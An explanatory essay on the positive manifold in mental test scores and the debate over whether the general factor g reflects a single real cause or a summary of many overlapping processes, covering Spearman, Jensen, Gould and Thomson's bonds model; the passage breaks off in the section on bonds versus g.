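# The positive manifold and the general factor g as evidence for a single dimension of intelligence

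## What the positive manifold is and how g is calculated from it

Psychologists measure mental ability with many kinds of tests, such as defining words, choosing the next figure in a series, and repeating a string of digits backwards. People who do well on any one of these tests tend to do well on the rest. This pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, is called the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, describe it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, found in hundreds of studies since the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904. Spearman also introduced the usual summary of the pattern, a single variable called the general factor, or g. Many people interpret g as the measure of one quantity, intelligence, that each person has more or less of. Whether the pattern supports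 that interpretation depends first on how g is calculated.

### Correlation, and what Spearman measured

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of people. Take each person's distance from the group average on one test, x, and on another, y. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where Σ means a sum over everyone in the group. The value runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. If two tests correlate at .5, people who stand one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on the first will stand, on average, half a standard deviation above it on the second. The group's level drops out of the calculation: ten extra points for everybody leave r exactly where it was. A correlation describes relative standing within a particular group, and another group may give another value.

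Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, started from Francis Galton's remark that able men were unusually good at telling apart small differences in weight. He tested 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, and a mixed group of adults. His sensory tests asked which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He did not define intelligence in advance but gathered several rough measures of it: rank in school examinations, the same rank adjusted for age, teachers' impressions of brightness, and common sense out of school. He asked the oldest girl in the village group and, separately, the second oldest child to rank their schoolfellows on common sense.

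Spearman correlated three senses with three intelligence rankings among the 24 oldest village children. All nine correlations were positive, the lowest was .25 and the average was .38. He then corrected for measurement error, which lowers correlations towards zero. He divided .38 by the square root of .55 × .25, where .55 was the average correlation among the intelligence rankings and .25 the average among the three senses. He got 1.01, and two further versions of the calculation brought the average to 1.00. He took this to mean that what the intelligence rankings had in common was the same as what the senses had in common. This is a bold inference from 24 children, and the result has a wide margin of error, since the correction more than doubles the raw figure and a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

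The better-known evidence came from the preparatory school. Spearman took the 22 boys who had music lessons and correlated their age-adjusted rank in four school subjects with their pitch discrimination and their ranking for musical ability.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | .83 | – | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
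| English | .78 | .67 | – | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | – | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | – | .40 |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, and the values decrease almost steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. Classics correlated most strongly with the other subjects and music most weakly, and the ranking stayed almost the same whichever subject he compared them with. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that the rest of what each branch involves is specific to that branch. Some branches were more saturated with the common function than others, which would produce the hierarchy.

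Spearman was more confident in his data than they justified. He put the probable error of the pitch and music correlations at about .03, but the ordinary formula for 22 boys and a correlation of .66 gives about .08. There was also contrary evidence from Clark Wissler at Columbia University, who had found that laboratory tests correlated on average only .06 with students' grades and .09 with one another. Spearman replied that university students are a selected group, which shrinks correlations, and that the Columbia staff had rushed each student through 22 tests and a set of head measurements in 45 minutes. Later work with larger samples and better tests supported his main point, that the correlations are positive, but not his claim that a single common function accounts for nearly all of them.

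### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea has a simple modern form. Put every test on the same footing, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write each person's score on a test as

score = loading × g + specific part

Here each person has a single value of g, which is the same in every equation. The loading is a fixed number for each test and, in this model, equals the correlation between that test and g. The specific part covers everything else in the score, including luck and measurement error. The model makes the strong assumption that the specific parts do not correlate with g or with one another. Any correlation between two tests must then come from g, and it equals the product of their loadings.

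Suppose a battery, meaning a set of tests that one group takes and an analyst studies together, has four tests with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5. The model fixes all six correlations:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (loading .8) | – | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Test 2 (loading .7) | .56 | – | .42 | .35 |
| Test 3 (loading .6) | .48 | .42 | – | .30 |
| Test 4 (loading .5) | .40 | .35 | .30 | – |

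The values fall in order, like those in Spearman's school table. Multiplying the correlations of two separate pairs of tests also gives exactly the same product, no matter how the four tests are paired. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives .56 × .30 = .168, pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives .48 × .35 = .168, and pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 gives .40 × .42 = .168. The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once (.8 × .7 × .6 × .5 = .168). The difference between any two of them, which Spearman later named the tetrad difference, is therefore zero.

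Researchers calculate loadings from correlations. If the correlations contain no error, three tests are enough. The squared loading of test 1 is the product of its correlations with the other two tests, divided by the correlation between those two. This gives .56 × .48 / .42 = .64, so the loading is .8. Real correlations contain sampling error, so a computer program finds the loadings whose products best fit the whole table. For Spearman's 22 boys, the fitted loadings are about .96 for classics, .88 for French, .80 for English, .75 for mathematics, .67 for pitch and .65 for music. The tetrad differences in his data are small but not zero. For example, the correlation of classics with French multiplied by that of English with mathematics is .83 × .64 = .53, while the correlation of classics with mathematics multiplied by that of French with English is .70 × .67 = .47.

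Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that g accounts for. In the four-test example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 43.5%. The model has five unknowns for each person (g and four specific parts) but only four observed scores, so the analyst can only estimate a person's g, using a weighted sum of the scores. The best weights count test 1 a little over three times as heavily as test 4, and the resulting estimate correlates about .89 with g. An IQ score is a similar but cruder estimate. It is the total of many subtest scores, rescaled so that the reference population, the group whose variation sets the norms, has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

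### Why an all-positive table always yields a general factor

Researchers have extracted a general factor from many test batteries. Another extraction is not new evidence that general intelligence exists, because the calculation produces a general factor whenever the tests in a battery all correlate positively.

The simplest kind of general factor is the weighted sum of test scores with the largest variance, which means it spreads people out as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. To calculate the variance, one multiplies the two weights and the correlation for every pair of tests, including each test paired with itself, and adds up the products. Because every correlation is positive, any pair of tests whose weights have opposite signs reduces this total. If all the weights were made positive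 without changing their sizes, the same pairs would increase it, so a sum with both positive and negative weights can never have the largest variance. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices of positive numbers, shows that no weight can be zero either, so every test in the battery must contribute in the same direction.

*Factor Models in Statistics* applies the same theorem to factor models, and Krijnen proved corresponding results for the models that psychologists use in *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices* (2004). If all the tests correlate positively and a one-factor model holds, all the loadings are positive. If the tests correlate positively and a hierarchical model holds, the loadings and the correlations between its factors are all positive. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway treat g as a mathematical consequence of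 the positive manifold, and the manifold as what needs explaining.

The positive manifold is an empirical discovery. Test scores could have been unrelated, or negatively related if time spent on one skill took time away from another. The size of the general factor is also empirical, because positive correlations guarantee only that the factor's loadings will be positive. If ten tests all correlated at .05, a general factor would still appear, but it would account for only 5% of the variance. If they correlated at .45, it would account for 45%. In a case like this, the factor is just a convenient way to restate the average correlation.

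Positive correlations always yield a general factor, but they can violate the tetrad rule. Suppose that tests 3 and 4 in the example both involve rotating shapes, and that their correlation is .50 instead of .30. The first tetrad difference becomes .56 × .50 − .48 × .35 = .112 instead of 0. The table still yields a general factor with four positive loadings, but a single factor no longer reproduces the correlations. Spearman's original hypothesis could therefore be tested, and it failed with larger batteries.

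### Group factors and the hierarchy

Spearman had already encountered the difficulty. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French pair had in common, so each pair also shared something that the other did not. He treated such cases as exceptions that appear only when two activities closely resemble each other, but later researchers found them throughout their data.

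For example, the WAIS-R, a widely used adult battery, has eleven subtests, which give 55 correlations. In one Scottish sample all were positive, from .14 (digit span with object assembly, a kind of jigsaw) to .72 (vocabulary with general information). The loadings on g ranged from .48 to .83. Block design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks, had a loading of .70, and object assembly .56. If g were all these two subtests shared, they would correlate at about .39, but they correlated at .58. Both involve putting shapes together, and the extra correlation indicates a group factor, which several tests share and the rest of the battery does not.

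In 1938, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with a small set of group factors called primary mental abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial ability. He first took these abilities to be independent of one another. Kovacs and Conway recount that they turned out to correlate, so psychologists reintroduced a general factor to account for correlations between abilities, rather than between tests as Spearman's had. Two kinds of model became standard. In a hierarchical model, the tests load on group factors, which in turn load on g. In a bifactor model, each test loads directly on both g and a group factor.

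The American psychologist John Carroll made the most thorough survey of this structure in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), which reanalysed more than 460 data sets. He arranged the results in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones above them, and g at the top. His scheme resembled one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who separated fluid reasoning (solving new problems without learned methods) from crystallised ability (acquired knowledge) and later added other broad abilities. Horn, however, did not accept a general factor above them. Test designers now usually build batteries using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which merges the two schemes. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed, with g above them in Carroll's version.

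Psychologists usually attribute 40 to 50% of the variance in a diverse battery to g. Kovacs and Conway trace the lower figure to a 2010 review by Ian Deary, Lars Penke and Wendy Johnson, and the higher to Arthur Jensen's book *The g Factor* (1998). The squared Scottish loadings average 48%, which is within this range. This is a large share for a single number that summarises eleven different tasks, but it leaves about half of the variance to group factors, specific abilities and error. Two people with the same g can therefore have quite different ability profiles (lists of scores on the separate abilities). The share is also not constant. In *What Is IQ?* (2019), Kovacs and Conway point to evidence that tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability.

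Placing g at the top of the hierarchy is partly a modelling choice. An analyst can instead leave g out and let the broad abilities correlate freely. The model with g is a restricted version of this one, so the model without g usually describes the data too, but it does not explain why the broad abilities correlate. The model with g seems to explain this, though how much it explains depends on what g stands for.

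### Psychometric g and psychological g

The term "g" has two meanings. Psychometric g is the general factor, a statistical summary of the positive manifold. Nobody disputes it, since anyone with a table of all-positive correlations can calculate it. Psychological g refers to a real property of people that causes the positive manifold. Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, held that the factor reflects a source of differences in performance on every mental test. Factor analysis alone cannot establish this claim about people.

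Kovacs and Conway warn of an "illusion of explanation" when readers move from g as a statistical result to g as a psychological trait. Saying that vocabulary and mental rotation correlate because both load on g only restates the correlation, unless one can also say what g is and how it affects performance. Burgoyne et al. (2022) write that a psychological explanation would have to identify the cognitive processes underlying g, show why some abilities relate to it more closely than others, and account for the clusters. No proposed explanation has yet fully met this standard. According to Troche et al. (2021), researchers have found no single function or process that fully accounts for the manifold or correlates perfectly with g.

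In 1904 Spearman wrote that a correlation shows "something common" to two series, and he gave two illustrations. The fortunes of two men rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock. The weather was thought to vary with sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. Spearman deliberately postponed the question of what his common function was. He called the difference between the two cases superficial, though much of the later argument about g concerns it.

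Psychologists now frame the question of what g is as a choice between two kinds of variable. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the first kind, a reflective variable, with a set of mediocre thermometers. A factor analysis of their readings from many times and places yields one factor, which is temperature. Temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it, and it causes the readings. Their example of the second kind, a formative variable, is an economic index, a single figure computed from many others to summarise the state of an economy or a company. The index changes because its components change, and it does not cause any of them.

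Interventions show the difference between a common cause and an index. Warming a room raises the readings on all the thermometers in it, but warming the bulb of one thermometer doesn't affect the others. A rise in the price of bread raises a price index, but nobody expects the higher index to raise the price of shoes.

On a reflective reading, g causes test scores, so a woman does well at both vocabulary and mental rotation because her g is high. A formative reading treats g as a summary of those scores. Kovacs and Conway, who favour the formative reading, compare g with socioeconomic status, an index of income, education and occupation. It would be odd to say that someone has a degree and a good salary because of her high socioeconomic status. They accept that IQ predicts important life outcomes, but this does not settle which reading is right, because a useful index and a real cause can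 both predict outcomes.

Defenders of the reflective reading have to say what the common cause is. The formative reading, as van der Maas and colleagues concede, does not by itself explain the correlations, so some other mechanism has to produce them. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can emerge from tests that draw on many small independent processes, with no single ability behind them. Whether g is real may also depend on the level of description. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway's theory, suggests that the general trait could be formative in biology, assembled from many separate features of the brain, and still be reflective in psychology, where it would act as a single cause of test scores.

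Calculating g leaves two questions open. The first is what causes the positive manifold. The cause could be a single property that contributes to performance on every test, an overlap among many small processes, abilities that help one another grow, or some mixture of these. The second is whether g can be used as a scale. Human g summarises how people differ from one another, which may or may not reveal an ability at work inside each of them, and a g score places a person within a human reference population. Researchers have since looked for general factors among animals and AI models. Ranking different kinds of minds on a single scale goes further than finding such a factor in any group, including humans, and the positive manifold may or may not support it.

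## The view that g is a real common cause

The oldest explanation of the positive manifold, the reflective one, is that people differ in one property that contributes to performance on every mental test. Its defenders disagree about what the property is, but most have looked for it in the brain.

### From mental energy to the speed of neurons

Spearman (1927) made the first detailed proposal in *The Abilities of Man*, suggesting that g is the amount of mental energy a person has, which the whole cortex supplies. He thought each kind of task also needs its own "engine", a particular group of neurons whose efficiency produces the specific part of the score. Someone with plenty of energy but a poor engine for music would do well at most things and badly at music.

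Spearman's evidence for mental energy was that mental activities compete with each other. Alfred Lehmann, for example, had found that doing arithmetic while pulling on a machine cut people's muscular work by about 22% in one experiment and 20% in another. He obtained similarly steady figures (25% and 24%) for water flowing through different pipes from one reservoir, and concluded that the same law governed both. Spearman inferred that the two activities drew on a single limited supply. But the experiment compares one person's tasks at one time, so it does not show that people differ in the size of their supply, or that such differences make test scores correlate. Spearman thought the hypothesis fitted the facts "as a glove does the hand", though he allowed cautious readers to say only that the mind behaves "as if" the energy existed.

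Arthur Jensen replaced energy with measurable properties of nervous tissue. He also conceded a point that many of his readers miss, writing in *The g Factor* that "it is wrong to regard g as a cognitive process" (Jensen, 1998). He added that g is not a design feature of the brain's circuitry either. Comparing two shapes and holding a digit in memory are cognitive processes, but g has no such content. Jensen regarded it as a source of differences between people, probably in the speed or efficiency of the neural processes behind all mental abilities. If everyone's neurons were equally fast and efficient, g in this sense would disappear, although people could still think. The objection that no single mental process appears in every test therefore doesn't apply to his theory, but the theory does depend on finding the neural property.

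In an earlier chapter, *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence*, Jensen named three candidates for the cause of g: how fast neurons conduct signals, how quickly their excitability oscillates, and how slowly the traces of new information decay. He argued that speed matters because information in working memory fades within seconds, and a faster brain can do more with it before it fades. He used a formula from psychologists in Erlangen, Germany, in which capacity is speed multiplied by duration. Their average adult processed 15 bits a second and retained them for 5 to 6 seconds, which gives a capacity of about 80 bits. A person with 10% higher speed and 10% longer duration would have 21% more capacity. These are still three properties rather than a single cause. Jensen suspected that decay might be a by-product of oscillation, but he called the link speculative.

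His main evidence came from reaction times. When people only had to respond to a light, their reaction time correlated about −.10 with g (negative because people with higher g tended to take less time). When they had to choose between responses, the correlation averaged −.35, and a combination of several such tasks reached about −.70. Nearly everyone got the tasks right without time pressure, so differences in knowledge can hardly explain the result.

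Jensen and the biologist Edward Reed also timed a signal travelling from the eye to the visual cortex in 147 male students, a trip that takes about a tenth of a second. They divided each student's head length by the travel time to estimate nerve speed. On the better of two measures, this estimate correlated .26 with scores on Raven's matrices, a test of non-verbal reasoning. The signal arrives before a person is aware of it, so clever strategies could not have sped it up. Jensen suggested that nerve speed might account for as much as 25% of the variance in g. The raw correlation gives only 7%, and the higher figure relies on estimated corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability among the students. Because the speed estimate uses head length, part of the correlation could also reflect head size instead of nerve speed.

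Detterman set a higher standard in *General Intelligence*: a single process that explains g should correlate with it above .80 before any correction for error, and should be simpler than the tests it is meant to explain. Most measures of processing speed correlate with g below about .60 even after correction, and typical correlations are near .30.

Other defenders of g describe the common cause differently. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson treats g as a general capacity for dealing with complexity, which matters more as tasks become more complicated. In 1988, the neuroscientist Richard Haier found that people with higher scores on Raven's matrices used less glucose in parts of the brain, which suggested that their brains worked more efficiently. In 2007, he and Rex Jung proposed that intelligence depends on communication between frontal, parietal and other regions. That theory locates g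 in many features of the brain at once. Deary (2002) warned that the structure of test scores need not match any structure in the brain, and that psychology might not yet have a model of the mind good enough to explain the mechanism. More than a century after Spearman's first paper, researchers have not agreed on a physical basis for g.

### Whether different batteries find the same g

If g is a property of people, it should not depend on which tests a researcher uses. Critics such as John Horn expected each test battery to yield its own general factor.

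Agreement between methods of factor analysis is weak evidence that g is a real common cause. Malcolm Ree and James Earles scored 9,173 American recruits on g by 14 such methods, and the scores correlated .984 on average. But all the methods used the same ten tests, and a theorem by Samuel Wilks shows that any two positively weighted sums of many positively correlated tests must correlate highly. A proper comparison would estimate g from different sets of tests.

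Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether different test batteries measure the same g. Their 436 adults came from a Minnesota study of twins raised apart, which also tested spouses and other relatives. Each person took 42 tests from three batteries during a week of assessments. The first battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, the second non-verbal reasoning and patterns, and the third was the Wechsler adult test, in which people mostly give free answers. The researchers fitted a separate hierarchical model to each battery, with its own group factors and g. The three g factors correlated .99, .99 and 1.00 with each other. A model with one g for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as a model with three.

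The follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), repeated the comparison with five batteries and a very different sample, 500 Dutch seamen. Most correlations between the g factors were at least .95. The exceptions involved a battery with only four similar reasoning tasks, and the lowest was .77. Broad batteries therefore recover much the same g, though a narrow one may not.

Jensen inferred from such agreement that a "true" g exists and that each battery provides an estimate of it, as repeated measurements provide estimates of a length. The results do answer Horn's criticism by showing that g is a stable summary. But any theory in which two broad batteries cover the same range of abilities would predict the same results, whatever made those abilities correlate. Johnson and colleagues noted that their findings provide no evidence about a biological basis for the factor, and that much of the variability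 outside it is reliable and recurs from battery to battery.

The manifold also appears outside the rich Western countries where psychologists do most of their testing. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham reanalysed 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries, totalling 52,340 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the samples. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged and a single general factor summarised them. The first factor accounted for 46% of the variance on average, about the same as in Western data. Positive correlations always yield a general factor, so the informative results are how widespread the positive correlations were and how large the factor was. These results make it hard to dismiss g as a product of Western schooling or culture alone. A cause found in all human brains would explain them, and so would any developmental process that all humans share.

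### What g predicts

In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues compared the scores of more than 70,000 English children on reasoning tests at age 11 with their national examination results at 16. The g factor from the tests correlated .81 with a general factor from the examinations. The correlation between general ability and job performance is lower and less settled. Psychologists cited an estimate of .51 for decades, but Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced it to .31 in 2022 after revising the statistical corrections behind it. A 2011 review by Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies covering over a million people in total, and found that those who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence tests in youth had a 24% lower risk of dying during the follow-up.

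Jensen argued that g is the "active ingredient" in such predictions, and that selection tests would be almost useless without it. Detterman was more modest, writing that g usually predicts about 25% of the variance in an outcome and at best about 50%, and that additional constructs such as practical or emotional intelligence typically add less than 10%. The English figure is higher partly because the analysis had removed measurement error from the two factors it related.

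These results are good reasons to use g scores in research and selection, but they do not settle whether g is a cause or an index. School examinations resemble mental tests, and Jensen pointed out that school and job performance are g-loaded. A correlation between the general factor in tests and the one in examinations is therefore partly the same positive manifold, extended to more tests. The link between g and death is harder to explain this way, but it could run through education, income or healthier habits, or good physical health could benefit both the brain and lifespan.

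### Brains and genes

Evidence from outside testing bears more directly on whether g is a cause. Jensen (1986) asked whether g has any reality beyond mental tests and factor analysis, and looked to biology for an answer.

People with larger brains tend to have higher g. In 2019 Simon Cox and colleagues analysed brain scans and test scores from about 29,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Total brain volume correlated .28 with g. Together, several measures of grey and white matter accounted for 5% of the variance in g in middle age and 14% in older people. White matter consists mainly of the fibres that connect brain regions, so it is a natural place to look for differences in speed. In a 2012 study of 420 older Scots, Lars Penke and colleagues found that general measures of the condition of these fibres accounted for about 10% of the variance in g, and were related to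 g through processing speed. This fits Jensen's theory. But these shares are modest, each measure summarises many features of the brain, and nobody has found a single physical quantity on which g mostly depends.

Jensen used another method to argue that biology is connected with g in particular. He ranked the dozen or so subtests of a battery by their g loadings, and again by their correlations with some physical or genetic measure. The two rankings usually agreed, with correlations between about .50 and .95. For example, subtests with higher g loadings tended to have higher heritability, meaning that genetic differences accounted for more of the variation in their scores. With so few subtests, however, anything else that varies with their g loadings would produce the same agreement. Knowledge is an obvious candidate, because vocabulary and information tests usually have some of the highest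 loadings.

Genetic studies have since measured the overlap directly. Detterman cites twin research that found shared genetic influences on simple cognitive tasks and complex intelligence tests. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues used DNA data from UK Biobank to estimate how far the same genetic variants influence seven tests. A general genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but the share ranged from 9% to 95% across the tests. So the tests correlate partly because they share genetic influences, and not only because of upbringing.

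A general genetic factor summarises a table of genetic correlations in the same way that g summarises a table of test correlations. Thousands of variants contribute to it, each with a tiny effect. They might all influence one property of the brain that affects performance on every test, or each might influence several separate abilities. A variant could also affect one ability that later helps others to develop. Any of these could produce a general genetic factor, so finding one does not show which is correct. The genetic factor supports the common-cause theory more than the stability of g or its ability to predict outcomes does, because it shows that the tests share causes of some kind, but it does not show that there is a single cause.

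### Whether g turns a statistic into a thing

The best-known critic of g, the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, called this kind of inference reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) he imagined correlating his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies over ten years. All five had risen, so they would all correlate and yield a strong general factor, but nobody would infer that they had a common cause. Gould also pointed out that an analyst can rotate the factors, which means describing the same correlations with different axes. Louis Thurstone's rotation left several separate abilities and no g.

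Jensen convincingly answers the objection that rotating the factors makes g disappear. This happens only if the analyst forces the separate factors to be uncorrelated, which scatters g's variance among them. If the factors are allowed to correlate, g reappears as a higher-order factor, as Thurstone eventually accepted.

Defenders of g answer the charge of reification by comparing g to concepts in physics. Jensen agrees that a factor is not a tangible thing, but says the same of gravitation and magnetism, which are still legitimate objects of science. Detterman develops the comparison at length, noting that Newton described gravity mathematically without knowing what produced it. By the same reasoning, g can be a valid scientific concept before anyone explains it.

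Detterman states this defence in terms of psychometric g, which he says summarises the positive relations between tests as gravity summarises the attraction between bodies. The defence works for psychometric g, but it does not establish a common cause. The law of gravitation also predicts what will happen if someone moves a mass or adds another, whereas a table of loadings does not predict what will happen to the other tests if someone improves at one of them. Gould's example is also a weaker objection than it looks, because his five quantities rose together over time, whereas mental tests correlate across people measured at about the same age. He showed that a general factor need not have a meaningful cause, but g may still have one.

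### Whether test makers discard the exceptions

Another objection is that the manifold results from the way psychologists build tests. If they throw away items that do not correlate with the rest, only positive correlations will remain. Test makers do select items this way to make scores more reliable, and Jensen acknowledges that selection gives them considerable control over the size of the correlations.

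Jensen argues that choosing the items does not let test makers control whether the correlations are positive or negative. His definition of a mental ability covers any voluntary performance that a person can repeat, that observers can judge by an objective standard, and that does not depend mainly on sharp senses or physical strength and skill. The definition does not mention correlation, so the abilities it covers could have been unrelated. Yet Jensen reports that psychologists have tried for a century and failed to find even a few truly uncorrelated items. Zero and negative correlations do occur, but they become rarer as samples grow larger and more varied, as one would expect of chance results.

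According to Jensen, test items drawn at random from a large and varied pool correlate only about .10 on average. But because these weak correlations add up across items, two separate tests of 100 such items each would correlate about .92, even if nobody had selected the items for agreement.

Thurstone's work is the strongest evidence against the objection, because he had every reason to keep tests that didn't correlate with the others. He tried hard to make tests that each measured only one primary ability, and they still correlated. One weakness in Jensen's reply is that his definition of mental ability excludes some candidates. He explains some results that contradict the manifold by saying that the task did not really measure a mental ability. He excludes bodily skill for this reason, and he concedes that nobody had determined how skill in understanding other people relates to g. The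 manifold is therefore very well established for the kinds of task in intelligence tests, but less so for tasks at the edges of that range.

### Whether g is fluid reasoning

One proposal is that the common cause is fluid reasoning. In many hierarchical analyses, the factor for fluid reasoning correlates almost perfectly with g, and Jensen concluded that the two are "one and the same". In a 2020 study that combined several modern test batteries, Jacqueline Caemmerer and colleagues also could not separate them statistically.

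Johnson and colleagues found that the vocabulary tests in their three batteries had g loadings of .81 or .82, while a slightly modified version of Raven's matrices, supposedly an almost pure test of g, had a loading of .67. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues call this the g paradox in *More than “just 1 g”?* (2026). If g is the ability to reason about new problems, it is odd that vocabulary tests measure it better than Raven's matrices do.

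Both results can hold in a hierarchical model because a test's loading on g is its loading on its group factor multiplied by that factor's loading on g. Suppose that fluid reasoning loads 1.00 on g and a matrix test loads .70 on fluid reasoning. The matrix test then loads .70 on g. If acquired knowledge loads only .85 on g, but a vocabulary test loads .95 on acquired knowledge, the vocabulary test loads .81 on g. The vocabulary test has the higher loading because it captures most of what knowledge tests have in common, while any one reasoning test captures only part of fluid reasoning.

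The arithmetic does not explain why knowledge is so closely related to g. According to Raymond Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge, so a large vocabulary is the result of years of good reasoning. Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues adopted this theory to argue that g is fluid reasoning and that acquired knowledge is only a summary of what people have learned. But Sarraf and colleagues point out that the most thorough test of the theory, by Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle in 2004, did not find that fluid ability drove later growth in knowledge. Cattell and Horn's theory also implied that genes would influence fluid reasoning more strongly than knowledge, and Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that studies have repeatedly contradicted this. In more recent DNA studies, too, genetic scores for cognitive ability tend to correlate more strongly with tests of knowledge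 than with tests of fluid reasoning.

A near-perfect correlation between two factors also does not prove that they are the same thing. Jensen equated g with the reasoning factor statistically, but he thought it was a mistake to treat abstract reasoning as the essence of g. He saw reasoning tests as a good way to observe g, but for him its nature remained a question about neurons.

Sarraf and colleagues propose two general factors. One is reflective, a real cause associated with fluid reasoning, and the other is formative, a summary of the many processes that contribute to knowledge. They found that tests of knowledge form a more tightly connected network than tests of reasoning. They also combined four genetic data sets and found that genetic influences seemed to act more directly on knowledge tests, though they describe the resulting second factor as weak. The proposal is new and needs independent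 tests. If it is right, a g score mixes a cause with a summary, and Spearman's single common function accounts for only part of the positive manifold.

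## The view that tests sample many small processes

Mental tests could correlate even if they did not all share a single function. Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small elements of the mind, and that two tests correlate because they share some of these elements. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) argued only that Spearman's evidence was not "crucial", because it was consistent with either the presence or the absence of a general ability, and he did not claim to have refuted Spearman.

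### Thomson's dice

Thomson made his case by throwing dice. Each die stands for one element of the mind, and the score on an imaginary test is the total of certain dice. One throw of the whole set represents one person taking all the tests. Two totals that share dice tend to be high or low together. If each total adds up ten dice and the two share four, they will correlate about .40 over many throws.

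All the correlations can be positive even when no die counts towards every test. Suppose test A is the total of dice 1 and 2, test B of dice 2 and 3, and test C of dice 3 and 1. Each pair of tests has one die in common, so every correlation is .50. A factor analysis of this table gives a general factor on which each test loads .71, yet each die counts towards only two of the three tests. Thomson's larger arrangements of dice produced a hierarchy like the one in Spearman's school table, again with no die common to all the tests.

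At this stage Thomson was using the dice as a counterexample, not a theory of the mind. Kovacs and Conway quote a footnote in which he denied that real mental factors add up as dice do. But he came to think sampling was the more likely explanation of the positive manifold, as Tredoux (2025) shows in a critical history of the dispute.

### From dice to bonds

Thomson called the elements bonds, and he was still revising his account of them in the fifth edition of *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951). He never settled what a bond is. It might be a gene, a piece of information, a practised skill or a habit of thought. He called a test "richer" if it used a larger fraction of the mind's bonds.

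The correlations follow from a short calculation. Suppose the mind has N equally important bonds, whose strengths vary from person to person independently of one another, each with a variance of 1. Test i uses each bond with probability p_i, with a separate random selection for each test. Everyone who takes a given test uses the same bonds.

Test i uses about p_i N bonds, and its score is their sum. Because the bonds are independent, the variance of the score is also p_i N. Tests i and j have about p_i p_j N bonds in common, and this number is their covariance, the unstandardised form of a correlation. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

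r_ij = p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j)

The number of bonds cancels out if it is large. With 10,000 bonds, four tests with p equal to .64, .49, .36 and .25 use 6,400, 4,900, 3,600 and 2,500 bonds respectively.

| Pair of tests | Bonds in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3,136 | .56 |
| 1 and 3 | 2,304 | .48 |
| 1 and 4 | 1,600 | .40 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,764 | .42 |
| 2 and 4 | 1,225 | .35 |
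| 3 and 4 | 900 | .30 |

These are the same correlations that a single g with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 produced in the earlier four-test example, and the tetrad differences are again zero. Yet only about 280 of the 10,000 bonds contribute to all four tests. In a battery of ten tests that each used 40% of the bonds, every correlation would be .40, but only about one bond in 10,000 would contribute to all ten tests.

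In this model, the general factor still corresponds to a person's total over all N bonds. A test that uses a fraction p of the bonds has a correlation of √p with that total, which gives .8, .7, .6 and .5 for the four tests. The general factor therefore accounts for a share p of the test's variance. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* reproduces a passage in which Thomson wrote that g is "as it were the whole mind" and that the tests are part of g. Thomson did not need Spearman's separate specific abilities to account for the rest of each score, because the rest arises from each test using only some of the bonds.

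He explained group factors by supposing that education and experience organise bonds into clusters. Two tests that draw on the same cluster share more bonds than they would by chance. If tests 3 and 4 both involved rotating shapes and shared 1,500 bonds instead of 900, their correlation would rise from .30 to .50.

### Why correlations cannot decide between bonds and g

In 2009, David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn revived Thomson's theory and showed that no statistical analysis of existing test data could distinguish it from Spearman's. This is because, as the calculation above shows, if an analyst subtracts from each score the part that the total of all the bonds predicts, the remainders do not correlate with one another. Spearman assumed the same about his specific parts.

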